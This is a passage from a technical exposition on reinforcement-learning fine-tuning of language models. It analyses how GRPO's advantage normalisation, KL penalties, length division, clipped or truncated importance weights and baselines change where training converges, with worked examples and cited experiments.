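1. The policy generates a group of G responses, often 8 or 16, and a grader gives each one a reward r_i.
2. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
3. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It stores the result as a constant, the advantage A_i, and multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by it.

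The advantage is therefore

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

If one response in a group of four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the program sets every advantage to zero.

GRPO also divides by response length, adds a KL penalty and clips the updates when it reuses samples. Leaving those aside, the expected update for a prompt is

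E[ (1/G) Σ_i A_i ∇log π(y_i) ]

### An objective that is always zero

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so their mean is zero for every policy. If the stated objective were the mean advantage, its full gradient would be zero everywhere. GRPO learns only because the program detaches the advantages.

The probability of drawing a particular group is the product of the probabilities of its responses, so the full gradient multiplies every advantage A_i by ∇log π(y_j) for every response y_j. GRPO keeps only the products with i = j. For each y_j, the other advantages in the group add up to −A_j, so the dropped products would exactly cancel GRPO's update. Making a good response more likely raises its group's mean, which lowers the other responses' advantages by a total equal to the good response's own advantage.

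The test for a moved fixed point isn't informative here. The dropped term is zero at every fixed point of GRPO, but the objective without the stop-gradient is always zero, so every policy is a stationary point of it. To learn where training goes, we need to find another function whose gradient is the GRPO update. The value of the loss again doesn't help, because its policy part is always zero just after sampling.

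### Subtracting the mean

Including a response's own reward in the group mean only scales the advantages by 1 − 1/G. This matters when the loss includes a KL penalty, because the factor shrinks the reward part but not the penalty. With mean subtraction only, groups of two halve the reward part, which has the same effect on the fixed point as doubling β. With groups of 16, the effective β is about 7% higher than the β that was set.

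Larger groups also estimate the mean more precisely, but the added precision seems to help little. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compared three runs with 128 prompts per batch. The first trained on 64 responses per prompt, the second trained on 256, and the third generated 256 to compute the advantages but trained on a random 64 of them. The third run did about as well as the first, and the second did best.

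### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and let p be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The expected update for that question is

E[(R − p) ∇log π] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

because E[R ∇log π] is ∇p and the baseline contributes nothing. The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is

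2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, the update is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Davis and Recht conclude that GRPO with large groups performs gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over questions, while REINFORCE does so on the average of p. They show that other advantages lead to other functions of p. Dividing by the variance gives roughly the log-odds, and averaging ∇log π over only the correct responses gives roughly log p.

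The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement in p. For an actual group size, the weight is an average over the possible numbers of right answers, and it is smaller:

| Success rate p | Weight, large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Chance that all 8 rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 7.14 | 2.57 | 85% |

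Without the division, the weight is the same for every question. The division therefore gives more relative weight to very hard and very easy questions, though their updates are still smaller than the rest. If θ is the log-odds of success on a question, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the large-group update to θ is √(p(1 − p)). This update is 3.6 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.02. Without the division, it would be 13 times as large.

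Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact update for a single group. If k of the G answers are right, the update is

√(k(G − k))/G · (average ∇log π of the right answers − average ∇log π of the wrong ones)

The first factor is the group's standard deviation, which would be squared without the division. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the update is zero, which is why very hard questions can't get the full weight in small groups. The weight never exceeds √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight. With binary rewards and a group size of two or three, every group with both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so the division only changes the learning rate.

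Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the division raised this share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

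DAPO discards groups in which all the rewards are equal. If the program replaces them with other questions, the relative weights don't change. If it resamples the same question until the rewards differ, the question's weight is divided by the probability of getting such a group. For p = 0.02 and groups of eight, this raises the weight from 2.57 to about 17.

### When the division moves the endpoint

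In two cases, both objectives reach their maximum at the same point. If there is only one question, 2·arcsin(√p) rises whenever p does. If the model can learn to answer every question perfectly, p = 1 on all of them maximises both averages. Davis and Recht make both points and add that the choice of objective may still affect how training reaches that point.

Bay and Yearick's simulation is an example of the second case. Each of 6,000 questions had its own parameter, so improving on one never made another worse. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of questions that started out hardest was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Both rates were converging to 1. Part of the gap may come from step size, because dividing by a number no larger than 0.5 at least doubles every update.

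The division can change where training converges when doing better on some questions means doing worse on others. Suppose a model can't tell two equally common kinds of question apart. It uses method A with probability q and method B otherwise. Method A solves 75% of the first kind and none of the second, while method B solves 50% of the second kind and none of the first. The average success rate is 0.25 + 0.125q, so without the division training converges to q = 1, where the success rate is 37.5%.

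With large normalised groups, training stops at q = 0.75, where the success rates are 56% and 12.5% and their average is 34.4%. The second kind's weight grows without limit as its success rate approaches zero, so training never drives that rate to zero. In smaller groups, the weight has a limit. Training stops at about q = 0.84 with groups of 16 and goes to q = 1 with groups of eight. Stopping before q = 1 lowers the average success rate, but some people might prefer it to a model that fails one kind of question completely.

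*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured a shifted endpoint in a trained language model. The reward included a diversity bonus, so the policy splits its probability between two answers at the fixed point. With groups of four, the calculated probability of the leading answer was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained with the division ended at 0.695. With groups of eight, the calculated probability was 0.792 without the division and 0.713 with it, and the model ended at 0.717.

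Some programs instead divide by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch, as described in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), so all questions in a batch get the same factor. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that this leaves the optimum of each policy update unchanged, whereas factors that vary between questions break its convergence guarantee. If the loss includes a KL penalty, however, the shared factor does change the optimum, as the factor of 1 − 1/G does.

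### Success rates under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the division can change what training converges to even for a single question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses this for large groups, binary rewards and an exact reverse-KL penalty. In each round, the advantages come from the previous policy, and the new policy maximises the average advantage minus the penalty. This new policy has the same exponential form as π*, with the advantage in place of the reward.

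A right answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1 − p)). They differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the success rate in round n is

p_n = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p_ref)/p_ref] · exp(−1/(β s)))

with s = √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε)

p_ref is the reference policy's success rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Any fixed point of this recursion is above p_ref.

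With p_ref = 0.25, β = 1 and a negligible ε, the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.770, then to 0.782 and 0.790, and settles at 0.810. Without the division, the KL-regularised solution has a success rate of 0.475.

The same equation also has an unstable fixed point at 0.887. A policy that got above it would continue to a success rate of nearly 1. As the policy becomes more certain, the standard deviation shrinks, so the advantages grow and can outweigh the penalty. If β is below about 0.99, neither fixed point exists and training goes to nearly 1 from any starting point, so a small change in β can determine whether the penalty holds the policy back.

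Mroueh's condition for local convergence requires the slope of the recursion at the fixed point to be between −1 and 1. The condition fails for p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, where the success rate jumps from 0.001 to 0.36, falls to 0.0015, rises to 0.15 and keeps alternating. A low success rate produces a very large advantage, so the next policy overshoots. The advantages computed from that policy are then too small to keep the success rate high. Small gradient steps would converge in this case because they only require the slope to be below 1.

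Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with β = 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this β, the recursion multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so even a question that the reference model solves once in a million attempts should end up with a success rate close to 1. The run probably stopped well short of its fixed points. The average distance to the fixed points shrank during training and then levelled off, and Mroueh attributed the remaining distance to computational and statistical errors.

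### Stationary policies with GRPO's own penalty

GRPO as originally published puts k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the fixed points for this version, ignoring clipping. They call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL. Any response that the policy still produces satisfies

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (β − A(y))

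where A(y) is the average normalised advantage that y would get in a group whose other members come from π. This is the forward-KL solution from the previous section, with the advantage in place of the reward. The constant λ in that solution becomes β because the advantages average zero.

For two responses with fixed, unequal rewards, let p be the probability of the better one and π_ref its probability under the reference policy. In groups of two,

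p = ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βπ_ref)]

and in large groups,

p = [1 + 2β²π_ref + √(1 + 4β²π_ref(1 − π_ref))] / [2(1 + β²)]

With π_ref = 0.25, β = 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0, these give 0.683 and 0.886, compared with 0.711 for the standard KL-regularised solution. The following table separates the effect of the penalty from that of the division. The first row uses a leave-one-out baseline.

| Reward part of the update | Reverse KL | Forward KL (k3 in loss) |
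|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 0.711 | 0.683 |
| Groups of two, divided | 0.711 | 0.683 |
| Large groups, divided | 1 | 0.886 |

The difference between 0.711 and 0.683 comes entirely from the forward KL. The rise to 0.886 comes from dividing by the standard deviation in large groups. Groups of eight with the forward KL lead to 0.839, so group size changes what training converges to as well as the noise. With the reverse KL, dividing by the standard deviation in large groups removes the fixed point below 1.

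Rescaling the rewards changes only the first row. If the rewards are 0.1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the entries in that row fall to 0.289 and 0.291. The other rows stay the same because the division cancels the scale. This means that β doesn't have to be retuned for each reward function, but also that a trivial difference in reward moves the policy as far from the reference as a large one.

Vojnovic and Yun show that the better response ends with a probability of at least 1 − β in groups of two and 1/(1 + β²) in large groups, as long as the reference policy produces it at all, however rarely. If the reference policy never produces it, its probability stays at zero. At β = 0.04, the default they cite from the TRL library, the lower bounds are 0.96 and 0.998.

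### Dividing by response length

Standard GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, which divides the response's whole update by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this biases the policy towards short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The zero-mean identity doesn't remove this bias, because the length varies with the response.

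If an unfinished response contains a mistake that it can't recover from, every way of finishing it gets the same negative advantage, say −1. Without the division by length, the update favours no ending on average. With it, the multiplier is −0.01 for a response of 100 tokens in total and −0.001 for one of 1,000, so the update favours the longer response. If every ending is correct, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.001, and the update favours the shorter response. The update neither encourages nor discourages a habit that lengthens all responses without changing their success rate, because the habit's positive and negative advantages cancel.

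Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length. They also found the division by response length in five open-source PPO implementations, including those of TRL, OpenRLHF and VeRL, although the PPO objective doesn't contain it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH questions. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, response length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effects. But dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of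 a long wrong answer, so removing that division would be expected to shorten wrong answers.

Length bias probably explains only part of the growth in other models. Liu and colleagues also measured responses to 500 MATH questions before and after DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, leaving out responses that hit the length limit. Wrong answers grew from an average length of 1,039 to 8,206 and right answers from 621 to 4,965, about eightfold in both cases. The bias alone would have made right answers shorter. The comparison is rough, because the questions the model still got wrong after training were probably harder.

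### Ablations without the divisions

For right-or-wrong rewards, removing the divisions has had little effect on accuracy. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps with groups of eight responses. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526 in one run, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs. Average accuracy across four variants of the normalisation ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 0.018. Hou notes that Dr. GRPO's lead is no larger than the variation between runs.

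*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on problems from the AIME 2025 competition, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. A problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. The solve rate, averaged over different numbers of attempts, was 51.8% for GRPO and 52.0% for Dr. GRPO.

The small differences are consistent with the limited effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5. In groups of 16, the factor is at most 2.1.

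Errors in grading weaken the effect further. Hou also trained with a grader whose verdicts were flipped at random 10% of the time, and in two runs the model achieved 91% and 106% of the usual improvement. On average, the flips shift and shrink the rewards. They also add to the standard deviation, so normalisation doesn't exactly cancel this average effect, contrary to Hou's argument. With the flips, the large-group weights for success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 are 1.60, 2.08 and 2.50 instead of 2.00, 3.33 and 7.14, which removes most of the extra weight on hard questions.

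Dividing may help by reducing noise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of these methods, describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing gradient variance.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more when rewards can take any value. Wei and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for their main comparisons on simulated control tasks, where standard deviations can differ by orders of magnitude between groups. Dividing by them can give too much weight to groups whose responses are almost equally good.

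*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After normalisation, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In the paper's experiment with detailed scores for open-ended responses, training without dividing by the standard deviation improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. But that version multiplied its advantages by 6, so any group with a standard deviation above 1/6 got a larger update than under normalisation. Some of the faster improvement may therefore have come from larger steps.

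## Reused samples and detached importance weights

GRPO's advantages, like most of the formulas so far, assume that the current policy generated the responses it trains on. Training programs often break this assumption on purpose, and *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, and a strictly on-policy method can use each response for only one step. Rewards that depend on running code or browsing the web can take minutes or hours to arrive, and an on-policy trainer has to wait for them. Large runs therefore generate and train at the same time, so the responses come from a policy that is several steps old.

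### The weight and its gradient

As before, π_old is the policy that wrote the responses. The importance weight, now written

ρ(y) = π(y)/π_old(y)

corrects for the difference between the policies, because the average of ρR over old responses equals the average of R over new ones. The current parameters have no influence on which responses are in the data, so the gradient has only a direct term. Two losses produce it:

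−ρA

−sg(ρ) · A · log π

The first differentiates the weight, and ∇ρ = ρ∇log π. The second detaches the weight and differentiates the log-probability. Both gradients are −ρA∇log π.

Without its stop-gradient, the second loss would have the gradient −ρA(1 + log π)∇log π. The factor 1 + log π is negative for any token with a probability below 0.37, so training would make such tokens less likely when they had a positive advantage. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, explains that detaching the weight lets it scale the gradient without adding extra terms.

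If every token is 1% more likely under the new policy, the weight of a 1,000-token response is about 21,000. Most programs therefore give each token its own weight and limit the weights. The two losses stop being equivalent once a limit applies.

### Clipping the objective or the weight

PPO limits the weighted advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

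where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. If the clipped expression is the smaller of the two, it is a constant and its gradient is zero. The intention is to remove the incentive to move ρ outside the range.

CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, limits the weight inside the second loss. With only an upper limit c, it maximises

sg(min(ρ, c)) · A · log π

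The limit now affects the size of the gradient but never removes it. The difference is visible on a single token. With ε = 0.2 and c = 1.2, these numbers multiply ∇log π:

| Weight ρ | Advantage | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

PPO ignores a token once the policy has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, but it doesn't limit the weight when the policy has moved in the opposite direction, as in the third row. *MiniMax-M1* shows that PPO's update is the detached-weight update multiplied by a mask, which is 0 in the first and last rows and 1 in the others.

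*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response. As *HISPO* (2026) writes it, the ratio is the geometric mean of the token weights, and every token's gradient gets the same multiplier. GSPO and PPO are identical for a one-token response. For four tokens with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a positive advantage, the geometric mean is 1.19, so with ε = 0.2, GSPO keeps all four tokens, while PPO drops the first. If the geometric mean were above 1.2, GSPO would drop the whole response. Taking the geometric mean keeps the ratio manageable (1.01 rather than 21,000 in the 1,000-token example), but the ratio no longer corrects for the change of policy.

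Clipping changes where PPO stops on one batch, but not where it converges with repeated fresh sampling. Suppose the old policy produced two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5. When the better response's probability p reaches 0.6, its ratio to the old probability reaches the upper clip limit of 1.2, and the worse response's ratio reaches the lower limit of 0.8. PPO therefore stops at about p = 0.6, however many steps it takes on those samples. With each round of fresh samples, p can rise further, to 0.72, then 0.864, and then towards 1. CISPO moves p towards 1 on the first batch.

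CISPO's update is also the gradient of a definite function when the samples are fixed and each response is a single decision. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives this function for a general truncated weight. It is the advantage times ρ when ρ is at most the limit c, and the advantage times c(1 + log(ρ/c)) when ρ is larger. For a positive advantage, this function keeps rising above the limit, though more slowly than ρ, while PPO's objective is flat there.

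### Which truncation moves a value estimate

A critic trained on old samples has a similar problem, because the rewards show how well the old policy did. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, a system for training game-playing agents on many machines, introduced a correction called V-trace. It replaces the target for V(s_t) with

V(s_t) + Σ_k γᵏ (c_t ⋯ c_{t+k−1}) ρ_{t+k} δ_{t+k}

where δ is the usual TD error and the weights have separate limits:

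ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π/π_old)

c_t = min(c̄, π/π_old)

Espeholt and colleagues prove that for ρ̄ ≥ c̄, and as long as the truncated weights don't average zero, this update has exactly one fixed point. It is the value function of the policy

π_ρ̄(a) = min(ρ̄ π_old(a), π(a)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄ π_old(b), π(b))

The limit ρ̄ determines what the critic converges to, while c̄ affects only how fast it gets there. At the fixed point, the average of ρδ is zero in every state. The factors c only multiply these averages, so they can't move the fixed point.

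Suppose the current policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the old policy used (0.1, 0.9), and ρ̄ is 1. Both minima are 0.1, so V-trace evaluates the policy (0.5, 0.5). If the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, the critic converges to 0.5, although the current policy's value is 0.9 and the old policy's is 0.1. With ρ̄ = 3 the critic converges to 0.75, and it reaches 0.9 only when ρ̄ is at least 9.

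A low c̄ does little harm by comparison. The c factors multiply along the sequence, so they cause most of the variance, and truncating them doesn't bias the result. Espeholt and colleagues prove that sampled updates converge when every state has its own value. When states share parameters, changing c̄ may change the fixed point as well as the speed of convergence.

CISPO truncates its weights in the same way. For a single decision, its expected update is

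Σ_y min(c π_old(y), π(y)) · A(y) ∇log π(y)

Apart from an overall scale, responses are weighted as if they had been sampled from the in-between policy. When c binds, the average of ∇log π under that policy is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline can affect the result.

### Baselines that pull or push

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see with no importance weights at all. The expected update is then

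E_old[ (r − V) ∇log π ]

where V is the baseline. Subtracting V adds V · ∇KL(π_old‖π) to the update, the same kind of term that k1 in the loss contributes on old samples. A positive baseline therefore pushes the policy away from the one that wrote the samples, and a negative one pulls it back, as Le Roux and colleagues point out.

Take two responses that the old policy produced equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. The update climbs the function

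½(1 − V) log p − ½V log(1 − p)

With V = −1, the coefficients of the two logarithms are 1 and ½. The function is highest when the probabilities are in the same 2:1 ratio, so the policy converges to (2/3, 1/3). With V = 0, the second coefficient is zero, so p approaches 1 and the update to the log-odds shrinks to zero. With V > 0, the second coefficient is negative and the function has no maximum. Training then pushes log(1 − p) down without limit, and the update to the log-odds approaches ½V.

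Truncated importance weights only partly remove the baseline's effect on where training converges. In this example, with weights capped at 1, training with V = −1 converges to p = 1, as it would on fresh samples. With V = −2, it stops at p = 0.75, compared with 0.6 without weights.

Converging to p = 1 is correct with two responses, but with three, putting all the probability on one response can select the wrong one. Suppose the old policy produced responses with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 at rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for a mean reward of 0.52. If the baseline V equals that mean, all the probability goes to the response with the highest π_old(y)(r(y) − V), which is the second response (0.108) rather than the best one (0.048). The policy then produces only the second response, so further rounds can't recover the best one. With V = 0, the first round ends at (0.19, 0.81, 0). Every later round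 multiplies the best response's odds by 1/0.7, so the policy eventually converges to it.

Arnal and colleagues proved the general result for a policy with a separate parameter for each response. When the baseline V is below the old policy's mean reward, training converges to a policy that is at least as good as the old one and usually still produces several responses. When V equals the mean, the final policy almost always produces only one. If training repeatedly converges and then draws new samples, it reaches the best response only when V is below a threshold that depends on the initial policy, so a very low V is safe but makes training slow.

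They checked this on a problem with 100 choices, where the old policy's average reward was 0.54. As the baseline crossed 0.54, the final policy went from using many choices to using one. Forty rounds of resampling didn't restore the lost choices. Baselines just below 0.54 also led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

When the reward includes a KL penalty and each response is a single decision, a baseline of β log Z makes every sampled update zero at the KL-regularised optimum π*, whichever policy generated the responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the baseline must have this value at π*, and that the group mean does. In the running example with an even reference policy and β = 0.5, training on samples from the reference policy converges to the correct p = 0.881 if the program subtracts the mean of the penalised rewards. Without a baseline,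 it converges to 0.728.

### Experiments with lower and higher baselines

Arnal and colleagues tested their method, AsymRE, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. They sampled eight responses per question from a copy of the policy that they refreshed only every 250 steps, and they used no importance weights. The baseline was the mean reward of the eight responses plus a constant shift.

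Training accuracy improved as a negative shift rose towards zero. At zero and above, accuracy collapsed on both training and test questions, sooner for larger shifts. In a further test with Llama, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable. These results agree with the predicted change at the mean reward, although the theorem treats each question as a separate problem. Arnal and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of the diversity that a model needs to answer many different questions.

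With a shift of −0.1, AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy in the same setting, though the researchers call for more tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the two methods on stale samples. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, AsymRE averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4. AsymRE scored higher on four of them and lower on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

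TOPR, a method from Le Roux and colleagues, gives responses with positive rewards a weight of 1 and those with negative rewards a detached weight of min(ρ, 1). A bad response that has become ten times less likely since sampling gets a weight of 0.1, so training pushes it down less strongly. They prove that this keeps the objective bounded, whereas any positive lower limit on the weight of bad responses makes it unbounded. A good response keeps its full weight even if the policy now rarely produces it, which makes it easier for the policy to relearn.

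In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K training question and was then trained on them in a single pass, without a KL penalty. REINFORCE without weights improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's responses didn't contain an answer in the required form. PPO stopped improving because most samples soon left the clipping range, as in the example that stopped at p = 0.6. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best. Training TOPR on correct solutions alone was stable but less accurate.

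Le Roux and colleagues describe a baseline as changing the effective share of positive examples in the data, and they found the best accuracy when this share was about 10–20%. By their formula, a baseline equal to the mean reward always gives a share of 50%, so the best baselines were above the mean, where Arnal and colleagues found that AsymRE collapses. TOPR's truncated weights probably explain the difference. They remove the push on a bad response once it becomes unlikely, so TOPR can learn more from mistakes without driving their log-probabilities down indefinitely.

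The truncation itself mattered less than this might suggest. In the default setup, ordinary importance weights did as well as TOPR, although their gradients kept growing and a separate limit on gradient size masked this growth. When that limit was raised from 1 to 100 and 60% of the examples were negative, training with ordinary weights made the model worse, increasing the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved it.

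### Prefixes written by the old policy

Weighting each token separately doesn't correct for the fact that the old policy also wrote the rest of the response. The weight of a whole response is the product of its token weights. To first order, this product equals one plus the sum of the token weights' differences from one, so separate weights are accurate when the policies are close. If two tokens each have a weight of 1.1, the sum gives 1.2 and the product gives 1.21. If 100 tokens each have that weight, the sum gives 11 and the product gives about 13,800.

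Older work on off-policy actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with a critic, shows how a missing correction for states can change the result. The usual objective is Σ_s d_old(s) V(s), where d_old(s) is how often the old policy visits state s. By the product rule,

∇V(s) = Σ_a q(s, a) ∇π(a|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇q(s, a)

where q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a in state s. The standard update keeps only the first sum. It treats q as a constant, which drops the effect of changing the policy in later states.

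Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, proved that changing the weight of each state restores the full gradient. In place of d_old(s), the update uses an emphatic weighting m(s), which satisfies

m(s′) = d_old(s′) + γ Σ_s m(s) P(s′|s)

Here P(s′|s) is the probability that the current policy moves from s to s′. A state gets extra weight if the current policy often reaches it from states that matter, even if the old policy rarely visited it.

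The counterexample has a start state and two later states in which the policy must use the same action probabilities. Action A leads from the start state to the first later state, where A gives a reward of 2 and B gives 0. Action B leads to the second, where A gives 0 and B gives 1. The old policy chose A a quarter of the time, so the start state makes up 50% of the data, the first later state 12.5% and the second 37.5%.

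In the two later states, the standard update compares 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 in favour of A with 0.375 × 1 = 0.375 in favour of B, so it always makes B more likely. Once A's probability in those states falls below a third, B becomes the better choice at the start too. A policy that starts out choosing A 90% of the time in every state ends up always choosing B, which lowers the objective from 1.08 to 0.875. With the emphatic weightings, the first of these later states initially has a weight of 0.575 and the second 0.425, and training converges to always choosing A, which scores 1.25.

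The best policy isn't a fixed point of the standard update, so the failure comes from a change in the fixed point rather than slow learning. As with the discounted policy gradient, this failure can occur only when states share parameters. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021), an extended version of the work, notes that the earlier theorem behind the standard update covered only policies with separate parameters for every state.

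The correction is hard to use on long sequences. Estimating m(s) from samples requires multiplying earlier importance weights, which brings back the variance that token weights avoid. Imani and colleagues therefore included a parameter that interpolates between the standard update at 0 and the full correction at 1. In the three-state problem, setting it to 0.5 was enough to reach the best policy. In a longer version with 11 states, even the full correction did worse than the exact weightings. The difficulty would be much greater for language models, whose responses can have thousands of tokens.

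### Final performance and speed in ScaleRL

A higher score after a fixed number of steps doesn't show whether a method converges to a better policy or just learns faster. *MiniMax-M1*, for example, reports that CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps with Qwen2.5-32B, which is mainly evidence about speed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate the two by fitting a curve to each run:

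R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the initial rate, and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway from R₀ to R_max, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured success on 1,000 similar problems held out from training.

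The first round of experiments changed one part of a basic recipe at a time. CISPO and GSPO both had a much higher fitted ceiling than the DAPO loss, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. How the program handled old samples mainly affected training speed. Sending new parameters to the generators after every step gave nearly the same ceiling as generating a large batch and taking several steps on it, but reached it with less compute. All three ways of scaling group advantages performed similarly, which is consistent with the small effects in the ablations of GRPO's divisions.

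Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the DAPO loss reached a ceiling similar to CISPO's, but CISPO had the steeper slope, with B at 2.01 compared with 1.77 for DAPO. They still prefer CISPO because its results depend less on the clipping limit.

A loss can therefore appear to lower the ceiling in one recipe and only slow training in another. Either the other parts of ScaleRL removed whatever was limiting DAPO, or the shorter runs didn't determine the ceiling accurately. The comparison of slopes also depends on the ceilings, because Khatri and colleagues calculated B by setting R_max to the average over all the runs and refitting the curves. Any real difference between ceilings would then show up as a difference in speed. Three repeated runs of the full recipe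 gave a margin of about ±0.02 for the ceiling, so small shifts are still possible.

The fitted curves predicted longer runs well. Fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours matched results up to 16,000, and a fit to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run matched its results up to 100,000. But these tests only doubled the compute, while a ceiling is a claim about unlimited compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this type of curve with one that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the training data with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more for programming and planning. The levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond most projects' compute budgets, so shorter runs can't show which curve is right.

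### When the sampling software gives different probabilities

Samples can be off-policy even when the parameters are up to date. Large projects generate responses with one program and train with another, because each is faster at its own job. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round after each addition, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The importance weight π/π_old is then not exactly 1 even before the first step. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.0125, the weight is already 1.25, and with ε = 0.2 the token contributes no gradient to PPO's clipped loss when its advantage is positive.

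Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic recipe. In the full recipe, the change made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They report large gains from the fix with GRPO and DAPO losses. Mismatch could therefore partly explain why the DAPO loss did poorly in the basic recipe and caught up in the full one.

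Importance weights can correct the remaining mismatch, but they have to be limited too. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes three ways to do this, which differ in what happens beyond the limit:

- The program can cap and detach each token's weight, as CISPO does, so the token keeps a gradient.
- It can correct the mismatch with one weight and apply PPO's clip to a second ratio, between the current policy and a recent copy in the training software. A clipped token then gets no reward gradient.
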